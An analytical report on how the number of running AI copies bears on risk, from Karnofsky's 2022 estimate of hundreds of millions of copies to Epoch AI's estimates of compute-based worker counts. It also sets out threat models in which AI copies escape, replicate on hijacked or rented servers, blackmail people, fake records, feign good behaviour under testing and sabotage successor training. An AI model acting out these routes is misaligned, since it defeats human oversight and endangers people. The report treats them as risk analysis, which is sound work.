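# How the number of AI systems affects the risk they pose, from thousands of human-level copies to billions

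## What changes when one AI system becomes many

An AI model is a file containing a very large collection of numbers, which a developer produces through a long and expensive computation called training. Any number of computers can then run the model at the same time, and each running copy is called an instance. One instance might answer a person's question in a chatbot while others write code or answer other people. Discussions of AI risk often focus on how capable a single system might become and whether it would do what its makers intended, but the danger may also depend on how many instances run at once and whether they could work together.

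In this report, a *copy* is one running instance of a model, with its own task and its own working memory. An *agent* is a copy that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and acts over many steps toward a goal. A *population* is all the copies running at one time that could work together, whether or not they come from one model. *Human-level AI* is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do remotely from a computer. This last definition follows *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022.

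Karnofsky compares a model to Windows, which cost Microsoft vastly more to develop than it costs anyone to run. Training compute is the computation used once to make a model, and running compute is the computation used each time copies of it work. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), roughly estimate both for a hypothetical AI as good as the best human researchers. They imagine that training it takes about 10^28 arithmetic operations, at least ten thousand times the perhaps 10^23 to 10^24 that a human brain performs in a lifetime. Running it for a second takes about as much computation as a second of human thought.

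When training ends, the computers used for it can run many copies of the model. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, expects millions of copies and makes this part of his definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Whoever trains the first such model will therefore own a population of them almost at once.

Adding a worker to that population would take only the hardware to run another copy. A human takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) puts the cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over the first 18 years. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that a developer can spread the cost of training over every copy, which makes it worthwhile to train the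 model more deeply than anyone could afford to educate a person. A firm could also duplicate a whole team that works well together. Patel gives his picture a 25% chance of being roughly right. That caution seems fair, because his picture includes copies pooling what each of them learns at work, and in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence still listed learning on the job among the weaknesses of AI agents.

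Human populations are limited mostly by food and medicine, while the number of AI copies is limited by chips and the electricity to run them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, points out that the stock of AI chips can double in a year, which no human population can do. Relying on chips also makes an AI workforce vulnerable, because it stops working when its servers do.

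### Three thresholds

People who disagree about how many AI systems would be dangerous often have different dangers in mind, and the numbers involved differ enormously.

The largest number is for takeover, meaning that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Karnofsky thinks that hundreds of millions of human-level copies could do this if they coordinated. Amodei imagines 50 million, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, and gives them "a fairly good shot". These figures are sizes at which each writer feels confident that humanity would be in trouble, not measured thresholds, and the writers make different assumptions about how able each copy is. Cotra prefers not to forecast this milestone, partly because people disagree about what would count as a takeover.

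A much smaller population might keep itself running and growing without permission. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a proposal for testing whether models can do this, describes what the AI would have to do. It would have to earn money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to obtain computing power. It would also have to install more copies of itself, get around obstacles, and either stay hidden from the police or withstand attempts to shut it down. The result would be a rogue deployment, in which copies run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them.

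In 2012, Sotala roughly estimated how large such a population could get using only stolen computing power. He started from the largest networks of hijacked computers then on record, about 350,000 machines, and assumed that personal computers would become a hundred times faster and that one mind needs 10^13 operations a second. The result was 12,000 copies. Every input is debatable, but the estimate shows that an AI could survive on hijacked computers and still have far fewer copies than in the takeover arguments.

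This differs from what Cotra calls a completely self-sufficient AI population, which could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. A rogue population that rents servers under a false name still depends on human power stations and chip factories. A self-sufficient one would have to run those itself, with robots, down to mining the quartz for silicon wafers. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly could not do this, though she thought it more likely than not within ten years. The milestone matters because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would not survive either. But it comes late, and in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests weaker versions that may be more useful to policymakers, such as how many people a given population of AIs would need to keep it going.

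One copy may be enough for a single catastrophic act. Amodei's main worry here is biological weapons. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas. Contagious agents were beyond its abilities and those of the other attackers he discusses. He fears that one capable copy could guide a malicious amateur through work that used to require a trained virologist. The copy would not need goals of its own or help from other copies, so the risk depends on how many people can rent a copy.

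These thresholds need not fall in order of size, since a copy that could help somebody start a plague might be unable to pay for its own server. But unauthorised growth could lead to takeover, and Karnofsky considers the case where humans cautiously run only a few human-level AIs. He describes it, in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because most of the world's computers would be available to any AI that broke into enough of them or found human allies to rent them. If that is right, a cap on the number of copies protects people less than it appears to. The argument depends on the first few copies making a lot of progress before anyone stops them, which is an assumption about security and policing as much as about AI.

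### Headcount and effective strength

A headcount is the number of copies running. Effective strength is what the population can bring about, which can be far out of proportion to its headcount. Sotala uses the term "optimization power" for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which he says depends on allies and resources as well as intelligence.

The number of copies has to be adjusted for what each copy can do. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million human-equivalent workers holds only for tasks that the AI can do. Even where the copies are excellent, other constraints may limit what they achieve. In *AI 2027*, a fictional but carefully worked-out scenario from 2025, a company runs 200,000 copies of a model that together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. That is nominally 1.5 million top programmers, but the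 company's research goes only four times faster. *AI 2027* attributes the gap to bottlenecks and diminishing returns on coding labour. These figures are forecasts inside a story, so they are evidence only of how informed people reason about such workforces.

The resources AI systems have matter at least as much as the number of copies. A copy that can only put text on a screen can do little except try to persuade people. The same copy could do more harm if it had a payment account, administrator rights on a company's servers or a fleet of drones.

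Independent decision-makers are the hardest thing to count. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and share their failure modes, security holes and biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about whole economies, where a fault in one popular model can spread to every application that depends on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents running on one base model can all fail on the same input, so extra copies offer little protection against failure.

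A standard statistical formula shows how much correlated errors can limit the benefit of adding copies. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, chosen purely for illustration, ten copies are as reliable as about five independent judges, and both a thousand copies and a million are as reliable as about ten.

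Buying models from several companies protects against shared errors less than one would hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. It is not yet known whether this holds outside simulated markets, but if it does, buying from several companies will help less as models improve.

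A common reassurance is that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as people do. Amodei doubts this because AI developers share training methods, and those methods may fail everywhere at once. A large share of the world's copies might then be misaligned together, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. This is a serious objection, but copies can make the same mistakes without sharing a goal or working together. If they share a blind spot, defenders may also be able to fool them all with the same trick.

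### A thousand fast copies or fifty thousand slow ones

Speed also complicates the count, because a developer can use the same chips to run fewer copies faster or more copies slower. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that a copy working at 50 times human speed needs about ten H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of AI computing power), while a copy at human speed needs a fifth of one. On those figures, either 1,000 fast copies or 50,000 slow ones could run on about 10,000 chips, ignoring some savings from running slowly. Either group would do 50,000 hours of human-speed work every hour.

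For some jobs, a large population of slow copies and a smaller population of fast ones do equally well. Suppose the task is to search 50,000 computer programs for security holes, and each program takes a slow copy an hour. The slow population gives each copy one program and finishes in an hour. The fast population also finishes in an hour, because each copy can search fifty programs in a row in that time.

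Suppose a single project takes 1,000 hours of work, and a tenth of that work is steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Sotala applies to digital minds, gives the speedup from *n* workers as 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the work they can share. When *f* is 0.9, the speedup stays below ten however many workers join. The 50,000 slow copies finish the shared part in about a minute, then need 100 hours for the rest. The fast copies finish the whole project in about two hours. Sotala adds that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, so having more copies can still increase the scope of the work even when it can't make the work faster.

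Amdahl's law also overstates the benefit of large groups because it leaves out the work of coordinating them. Greenblatt and Lifland try to account for this with an illustration in which a fiftyfold increase in researchers, from 4,000 to 200,000, multiplies the value of their labour by only a little over three. They assumed this penalty rather than measuring it, but few people who have worked in a large organisation would find it unreasonable.

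The slow population has some advantages. Thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell culture that takes a week, so a fast copy spends most of that week waiting. Fifty thousand slow copies can hold 50,000 telephone conversations at once. A thousand fast ones could match that only if each kept track of fifty conversations in one working memory. Slow copies might also be easier to hide, because on these figures each fits on part of a single chip, while a fast one needs about ten chips working together.

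"Fifty times human speed" also needs careful interpretation, because Greenblatt and Lifland's figure includes a factor of three for working around the clock. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines speed by how long a task takes to finish, regardless of how fast the AI thinks, and states it separately from the number of agents. This is sensible, because a claim about "a million AIs" is hard to assess without knowing their speed.

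Arithmetic of this kind can compare two populations, but it cannot show whether the danger becomes different in kind above some size, or whether ability and resources matter so much more that number is relatively unimportant. It also cannot predict what agents would do with their numbers. An amoral agent gives no weight to human interests or moral rules except where they serve its goal. It may be just as indifferent to other agents, so it is far from obvious that a million such agents would join forces. If they did begin to act together, it would matter a great deal whether anyone outside the company running them had warning.

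## The 2022 argument that human-level copies could defeat humanity by number

In his 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers who would win if, "for some weird reason", people kept building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves for later the question of whether AI systems would join forces. He thinks the AI systems could defeat humanity, by which he means literally killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

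Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems only about as able as skilled people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Earlier versions of the argument relied on an AI far cleverer than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system that could invent new weapons, hack computers across the world and manipulate people at will. Karnofsky finds that plausible, but many people doubt that extra intelligence would bring such powers, and he wants an argument that holds even if they are right.

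Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming. Unlike the people on that planet, though, the copies would run on servers that people on Earth own and could switch off. Much of his essay is about how the copies might get around this.

### How he gets several hundred million copies

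Karnofsky takes his method from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. He assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The rest is division:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

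A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years. Whoever trained the model could use the same amount of computation again to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would equal about 6% of that number, within Karnofsky's range of 5 to 10%. They would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one.

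The 10^30 operations are enough to run 317 million copies for a year each, but the number that can run at once depends on how fast the developer's computers are. If training took a year, the same computers could run 317 million copies at a time. If it took three months, the computers must be four times as fast, so they could run nearly 1.3 billion.

Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth as much compute as Cotra's central estimate, and that the training budget is about ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. Both assumptions increase the number of copies. He chose them to describe a case in which human-level AI comes fairly soon, and he notes that her central assumptions would give an even larger population at a later date, because they also imply a much larger training run.

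The result changes in proportion to both inputs, and nobody knew either well in 2022. By Greenblatt and Lifland's more recent figures, training takes as much computation as 10,000 to 100,000 human lifetimes of thought. If a lifetime is about thirty years, the same computation could run 300,000 to 3 million copies for a year. That would be an enormous research staff, but 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's population.

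### From hundreds of millions to billions

Karnofsky treats his figure as a starting point. The copies could earn money, which they or their owners could use to rent more computers. The copies could also find ways to run AI with less computing power, so that the same computers could run more copies. Either way, a larger population would make further growth easier, and he thinks it could quickly reach billions.

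In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky explains the feedback more fully. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which produced more resources, which led to more children. That loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when people who got richer stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because more resources can be turned directly into more copies. If the copies double their own efficiency, there are then twice as many of them to look for the next doubling.

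Whether this growth sustains itself depends on how much each doubling improves the copies' efficiency. Suppose that doubling the number of copies leads to research that multiplies their efficiency by 2^*k*. If *k* is 1 or more, each doubling produces at least one more, and growth continues until something else stops it. If *k* is less than 1, each gain is smaller than the last, and one initial doubling leads to 1/(1 − *k*) doublings in total. With *k* at 0.5, that is two doublings, which would take 300 million copies to 1.2 billion. Matching the world's working-age population would take about four doublings.

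Nobody can measure *k* for a workforce that doesn't exist yet. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky gives even odds that once AI systems match human AI researchers one for one, the field will make several years' progress in six to twelve months.

The supply of chips limits growth through spending. If the copies had to rely on new chips, and the stock doubled every year as Epoch AI thinks possible, four doublings would take four years. Renting existing chips would be quicker, but other customers want them too.

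Karnofsky's concern depends heavily on how fast AI advances. He told Wiblin and Harris that he wouldn't be very worried if AI systems spent a decade slightly below human ability, a decade roughly level with it and a decade slightly above, because people could adapt along the way.

### Many copies or few

The essay's appendix describes two ways the copies might win. In the one Karnofsky expects by default, people create most of the copies because it is profitable. The developer runs hundreds of millions of them, and other companies adopt them. Eventually the copies take part in high-level business decisions and perhaps operate cars and military drones. People catch a few stealing or lying, but nothing makes the world stop using AI. The rest behave well and wait, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks on a government that would crush them.

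The copies are vulnerable because people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. So they first need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and factories without interference. They might persuade or blackmail people into buying land and renting servers in their own names. They might find security holes in a company's systems and fake the records, so that they appear to be working on profitable projects while using the servers for themselves. If they already operated enough weapons, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government. The headquarters would grow until the losses from attacking it looked too great, and copies elsewhere would then join in.

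The other scenario, "dry tinder", is a cautious world where people allow human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computers. One escaped copy makes a few more and starts earning money, which its human allies spend on more servers. To an outsider, the allies might seem to be renting computers for a trading business. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this "in many ways even more dangerous", because an escaped AI would have little competition for server space. In a world already full of AI, people are using most of the suitable computers and would have reason to notice losing them.

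This argument is a good reason not to rely on a cap, but a weak reason to think that more copies would be safer. Growing from ten copies to 300 million takes about 25 doublings, or about two years at one doubling a month. On Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of a fifth of an H100 per copy, the final population would need about 60 million of those chips, which would be hard to disguise as a trading business. In the default scenario, people expand the population for the AIs. A careful world also has fewer copies to watch, and its people presumably chose caution because they were worried.

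Limiting the number of copies while still building data centres leaves spare computers for any AI that escapes. Limiting the chips too, or keeping good track of who rents them, would give the escaped AI much less room to grow. Karnofsky's advice for the careful world is to worry about any AI that can find enough security holes to escape, which concerns security more than numbers.

### What the argument takes for granted

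Both scenarios assume that the copies want to defeat humanity and will cooperate to do it. Karnofsky acknowledges this and argues for neither assumption in the essay. He says little about how the copies would coordinate beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. He thinks the exercise is worthwhile anyway, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried, and anyone who builds one ought to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous.

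The argument is reasonable, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the copies would cooperate. The soldiers in any army could overpower their generals if they all agreed to, but mostly they don't. People find it hard to act together because they want different things, distrust each other and get caught while organising. Whether copies of one model would coordinate more easily is much disputed.

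Karnofsky has since expressed his own doubts. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that AI systems near human level might have their own goals but coordinate badly, and so might end up cooperating a good deal with people. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that many obstacles to a takeover would probably involve coordination, for example between AIs at different companies. But he added that if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, humanity would be in a lot of trouble.

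The same assumption affects his replies to common objections. One is to ask how software without a body could conquer anyone. Karnofsky replies that it could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money. Amodei adds that people already do many things for others they have never met. It seems right that AIs could win this way, but keeping control afterwards is harder. Until the AIs were self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, they would need many people to keep working for them, and those people could stop.

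Karnofsky responds to the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check by arguing that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. But this follows only if the AIs side with one another against humans. If most stay loyal to their owners, a larger population makes a revolt harder. He allows for this in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he hopes that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. Amodei is less reassured, because some technologies may favour attackers so much that a small misaligned minority could do great harm despite the other AIs.

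Karnofsky expects some warning signs of a takeover but doubts that people could stop it in time, since in revolutions and civil wars people start fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. The comparison is fair, though governments also foil plots before fighting starts. He makes a better case in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, where he compares testing an AI to King Lear asking his daughters how much they love him. Two of them flatter him until he has given them the kingdom. An AI that behaves well only because it can't seize power will also behave well in a laboratory, where it has no chance to do so. The number of copies matters because the same model might behave differently once enough copies are running for a takeover to look possible, and testing one copy might never reveal this.

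There is some evidence that models can recognise a test. Amodei reports that his company Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so during some of its pre-release evaluations. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, it became more misaligned. These findings make good test results less reassuring, though they fall far short of showing that models can patiently plan a revolt.

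By 2025 Karnofsky thought that the best strategy for hostile AIs might be to do nothing wrong until people had put them in charge of almost everything. He also told 80,000 Hours that many customers use AI under agreements that require deleting every record of what it did, so investigators might not know that an AI had caused a disaster. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that waiting is risky for an AI because developers keep replacing their models, and the next one may not share its goals. Karnofsky agreed, and said this would give the older AI a reason to interfere with the training of its successors. He therefore thinks people should guard the training process especially closely.

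### How much the number matters

Even if all this is true, it may not be possible to use several hundred million new workers at once. Someone would have to decide what each copy should do, who should check its work and how to stop the copies getting in one another's way. New drugs would still need trials, and new machines would still need factories. Research may be easier to divide up than most work, and some copies could manage others, but the last hundred million would probably add much less than the first.

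This weakens Karnofsky's argument more than his conclusion. A small fraction of the copies he imagines might be enough to defeat humanity if they had a safe headquarters, human allies and a powerful new weapon. A government racing against a rival might even build the headquarters for them, as a guarded data centre with its own power supply. But the danger would then come from what the copies could invent and who protected them, and comparing their number with the world's workforce would be little help in judging it.

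Karnofsky has shifted his emphasis in this direction. He told 80,000 Hours that at the start of a conflict, humans would have the vast majority of the resources and the advantage of defending, but that better technology can overcome both. On this view, a large population is dangerous mainly because of the research it could do. He thinks a million extra scientists would speed up a field a great deal, while a million extra experts in persuasion would achieve very little.

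The cost of running each copy is a more direct problem for his arithmetic. Since 2024, developers have got better results by having models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes each answer cost more. If the first human-level AI needs a lot of this reasoning, Karnofsky's training budget pays for far fewer copies:

| Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
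|---|---|
| 10^14 (Karnofsky's assumption) | 317 million |
| 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^16 | 3.2 million |
| 10^17 | 317,000 |

A population of 317,000 could still do a lot of research, but it could not come close to outnumbering humanity.

Karnofsky anticipated part of this on Cold Takes. He notes that a developer might run fewer copies of a larger model, and argues that their total output should be at least that of several hundred million human-like copies. This holds if a smaller model already reaches human level and the developer chooses to run a larger one instead, but not if only the larger model reaches human level.

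A better reply to the cost objection is that running costs fall. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that, by various measurements, the same AI performance needed about 15 to 18 times less computation than it had a few years, or perhaps a decade, earlier. Expensive reasoning might delay the enormous population without preventing it. The delay would be valuable because it would give people time to study a smaller population first. The objection also depends partly on what counts as a copy, since one way to spend more on reasoning is to run many copies on the same problem and compare their answers.

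In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky imagines a company that adds a million copies of its best researchers. The figure is hypothetical, not a revised forecast, and he acknowledges that the number depends on how much computation each copy uses.

### The "country of geniuses"

Amodei gave the argument a new form in 2026. He asks readers to imagine advising a government on national security when a new country of 50 million AI geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. He doesn't derive the 50 million figure. His definition of powerful AI requires only millions of copies, each running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he says this matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027.

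In Amodei's thought experiment, the country of geniuses can take ten "cognitive actions" for every one that humans take. Fifty million people thinking ten times as fast do as much thinking as 500 million at normal speed, which is close to Karnofsky's several hundred million workers. The match is probably a coincidence, and each of Amodei's geniuses is far more able than one of Karnofsky's.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies are hostile and asks whether they would win. Amodei thinks they could win, and says the key question is whether they would choose to try. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce a drive for power, and thinks its supporters have mistaken a vague argument for proof. He thinks models learn a wide range of human-like characters from their training text. Some of these might be destructive, or a model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity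 deserves extinction for how it treats animals. If every copy of a model had the same flaw, many might act on it without agreeing on a plan first, which would supply some of the coordination that Karnofsky assumed.

Karnofsky's views are not independent of Dario Amodei's. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. He also told Wiblin and Harris that much of his belief in the power of simply making AI models bigger came from Dario.

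Neither thinks that defeat is inevitable. Amodei believes the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and Karnofsky sees roughly a 50% chance of things going well even if people remain reckless. Part of Karnofsky's hope comes from the large number of copies. If human-level copies are mostly cooperative, or at least can't yet defeat humanity, people could set them to work on making AI safe. In one month, 300 million copies could do 25 million years of work. This would mean relying on AI systems that nobody yet trusts to help make AI trustworthy. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that there was "a lot to hate about this idea", but he thinks it could work.

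## How many human-equivalent AI workers today's computers could run

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies was based on a hypothetical training run. In 2025, Epoch AI made a similar estimate for OpenAI, based on the computers the company already used. It estimated that they could run about 7 million human-equivalent workers, defining one worker as enough AI computation to do a person's day of work on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI called the calculation speculative and gave a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Because the top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, the steps of the calculation deserve more attention than the result.

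### Counting in tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that average about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI was producing each day with GPT-5, its main model at the time.

The first way to estimate the number starts from the hardware. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips. About 44% of this, or the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, was running models, and the rest went to training and experiments. Chips running models reach only a fraction of their rated speed (Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30%), so these could do roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

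The second method starts from customer use. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Businesses that connect their own software to the model might add another 4 trillion. The total is 20 trillion tokens a day, near the low end of the hardware range, and the combined estimate was 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so the figure is at least believable for a company of this kind.

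An error of a factor of two or three in any of these figures would matter little compared with the uncertainty in the next step, deciding how many tokens make up a day's work. One approach uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI takes to be about 380 words a minute. That comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would be the daily work of 80 million people. But there is little reason to believe that a token from GPT-5 does as much work as a token of human thought, as this approach assumes. GPT-5 may write pages of reasoning to settle something a programmer sees at a glance. It can also translate a document in far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it.

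The other approach counts the tokens an AI uses to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives them software tasks, such as debugging a program, and compares their performance with how long people take. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so GPT-5's daily output equals a day's work by 2.4 million to 24 million people.

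The final figure of 7 million draws on both approaches, but it is almost exactly the geometric mean of the two ends of the METR range, so it seems to be based mostly on the software tasks. That weighting seems right, since a finished task is better evidence of work than the amount of text produced. But it means that a figure people will quote about workers in general is based mostly on programming.

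The same figures show why a company would want to run so many. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, at $10 per million tokens, does an hour-long software task for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour's work.

### Dividing by a brain, or by a chip

Earlier estimates often divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI tries this too, using a common guess of 10^15 operations a second for the brain, which is 8.64 × 10^19 a day:

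10^25 operations per day ÷ 8.64 × 10^19 operations per brain per day ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch AI rounds the figure of 116,000 to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. This must be a mistake, because 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. The corrected gap still needs explaining. It means GPT-5 does a person's daily work with about a sixtieth of the operations a brain performs in 24 hours.

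Part of the reason is that the brain is also active outside working hours. Counting only eight hours of its activity a day triples the result to about 350,000 workers and cuts the gap to 20 times. Some of the brain's computation also goes to running the body. The main reason is probably that the token method leaves out every task GPT-5 fails at. If a model can't do a task however long it tries, the number of tokens it needs per success is infinite, and including any such task would make the average infinite too. The brain method has the opposite weakness. It assumes that somebody will eventually write software that is as capable as a brain and needs no more computation, and it doesn't measure what existing software can do. Estimates of the brain's computation are also uncertain. With the 10^14 operations a second that Karnofsky assumed for each copy, OpenAI's chips would support 1.2 million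 copies.

A third method starts from how fast a chip produces text. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous writer devrandom uses the example of Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about 24,000 H100s. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with a model of that size. If each copy needs 40 tokens a second, a chip can run 50 copies and the training cluster can run 1.2 million. Devrandom assumes that these ratios will hold for human-level AI, which seems generous, since Meta was already training a larger version of Llama 3 with 400 billion parameters.

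The methods imply very different numbers of chips per worker. The brain division implies about four H100s, while Greenblatt and Lifland's figure was 0.2 for a copy working at human speed. Epoch AI's central estimate implies 0.07, and devrandom's copies need only 0.02. Some of this 200-fold spread comes from counting different things, because Greenblatt and Lifland had in mind an AI as good as the best human researchers, and Llama 3 is far less capable. But with a spread this wide, a writer can also easily get a frightening or a reassuring number by choosing a method.

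A human-equivalent worker is also different from a copy. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 220 million a second, enough for 5.5 million copies running day and night at devrandom's 40 tokens a second. This happens to be close to 7 million, but the count depends on the assumed speed.

### Whose computers to count

OpenAI's stock of chips has grown since that estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates it at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and running models for users. At the earlier estimate's number of workers per chip, half of this stock would support nearly 13 million workers, and all of it would support 25 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly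 triple what it spent in 2025, so today's figures are probably much higher.

These are still one company's computers. Karnofsky and devrandom also begin with what a single developer used for training, but the count may need to include other computers. Suppose a company had an AI that could do any skilled remote job. The company could turn an hour of chip time into an hour of skilled labour, so it could outbid almost every other customer for rented chips and spend the profits on renting more. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, and the chips would end up running human-level AI whoever won. Thieves might also copy the model file, or the AI might escape, and the developer's budget would then no longer limit the number of copies. On this view, the estimate should divide the whole world's computing power by what each copy needs.

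A developer might not be able to expand beyond its own chips right away. Other customers have already reserved much of the world's cloud capacity under long contracts. The developer would need time to raise money and to persuade employers to hand over their work, and a government might forbid it to run the model on anyone else's servers. But these obstacles would mostly just delay expansion. A count based on the developer's own chips describes the first months after human-level AI arrives, when a great deal could happen, but it isn't an upper limit on the number of AI workers.

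The answer depends heavily on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The five leading developers Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) were using about 6.1 million between them at the end of 2025, based on the sum of its central estimates. More than half of the world's AI computing power was therefore held by others or used for other work, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* suggests. Anyone trying to rent the rest would mostly deal with a few sellers, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. They would also find the chips busy, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the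 world's capacity to produce them.

If each worker needs 0.07 chips, 15 million H100-equivalents would run about 220 million workers. That is close to Karnofsky's figure, though his copies could do any remote job and these could do only what GPT-5 could do. The interval around the 220 million estimate runs from about 12 million, the workforce of a medium-sized country, to 9 billion, more than the world's population.

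### A thousand, a million and a billion workers

The same rate can be used to estimate how many chips and how much electricity populations of different sizes would need. Dividing 480,000 chips by Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of workers gives 0.07 H100-equivalents per worker, and dividing by the low and high ends of its interval gives 1.2 and 0.0016. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power use of an installed H100 at 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment around it.

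| Workers | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Range for chips | Electricity, using H100s | Range for electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 1.6 to 1,200 | 100 kilowatts | 2.3 kilowatts to 1.7 megawatts |
| 1 million | 70,000 | 1,600 to 1.2 million | 100 megawatts | 2.3 megawatts to 1.7 gigawatts |
| 1 billion | 70 million | 1.6 million to 1.2 billion | 100 gigawatts | 2.3 to 1,700 gigawatts |

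Newer chips would need less electricity. One GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, draws 2,090 watts but computes as much as 2.53 H100s, so it uses about 43% less power for the same computation. However, cooling and other losses can add 10% to 70% to the computing equipment's power draw.

A thousand workers would use about as much electricity as 80 American homes. Even at the high end of the range, they would need less than 0.1 per cent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A million workers would use as much electricity as 80,000 homes, or about a twentieth of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. Any leading developer could easily run that many, though they would be much harder to hide than a thousand.

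On the central estimate, a billion human-equivalent AI workers would need more than four times as many AI chips as the world had at the end of 2025, and about twenty times New York City's average electricity consumption. On the low estimate, OpenAI's chips alone would already have been enough, while on the high estimate the workers would need eighty times the world's stock. This range is too wide to show whether a billion AI workers is a near or distant prospect.

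If the central estimate is roughly right, it may not be very far off. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Starting from 15 million, growth at either rate would pass 70 million during 2027. Those chips would also have other uses, and growth could be slower because power stations take longer to build than chips.

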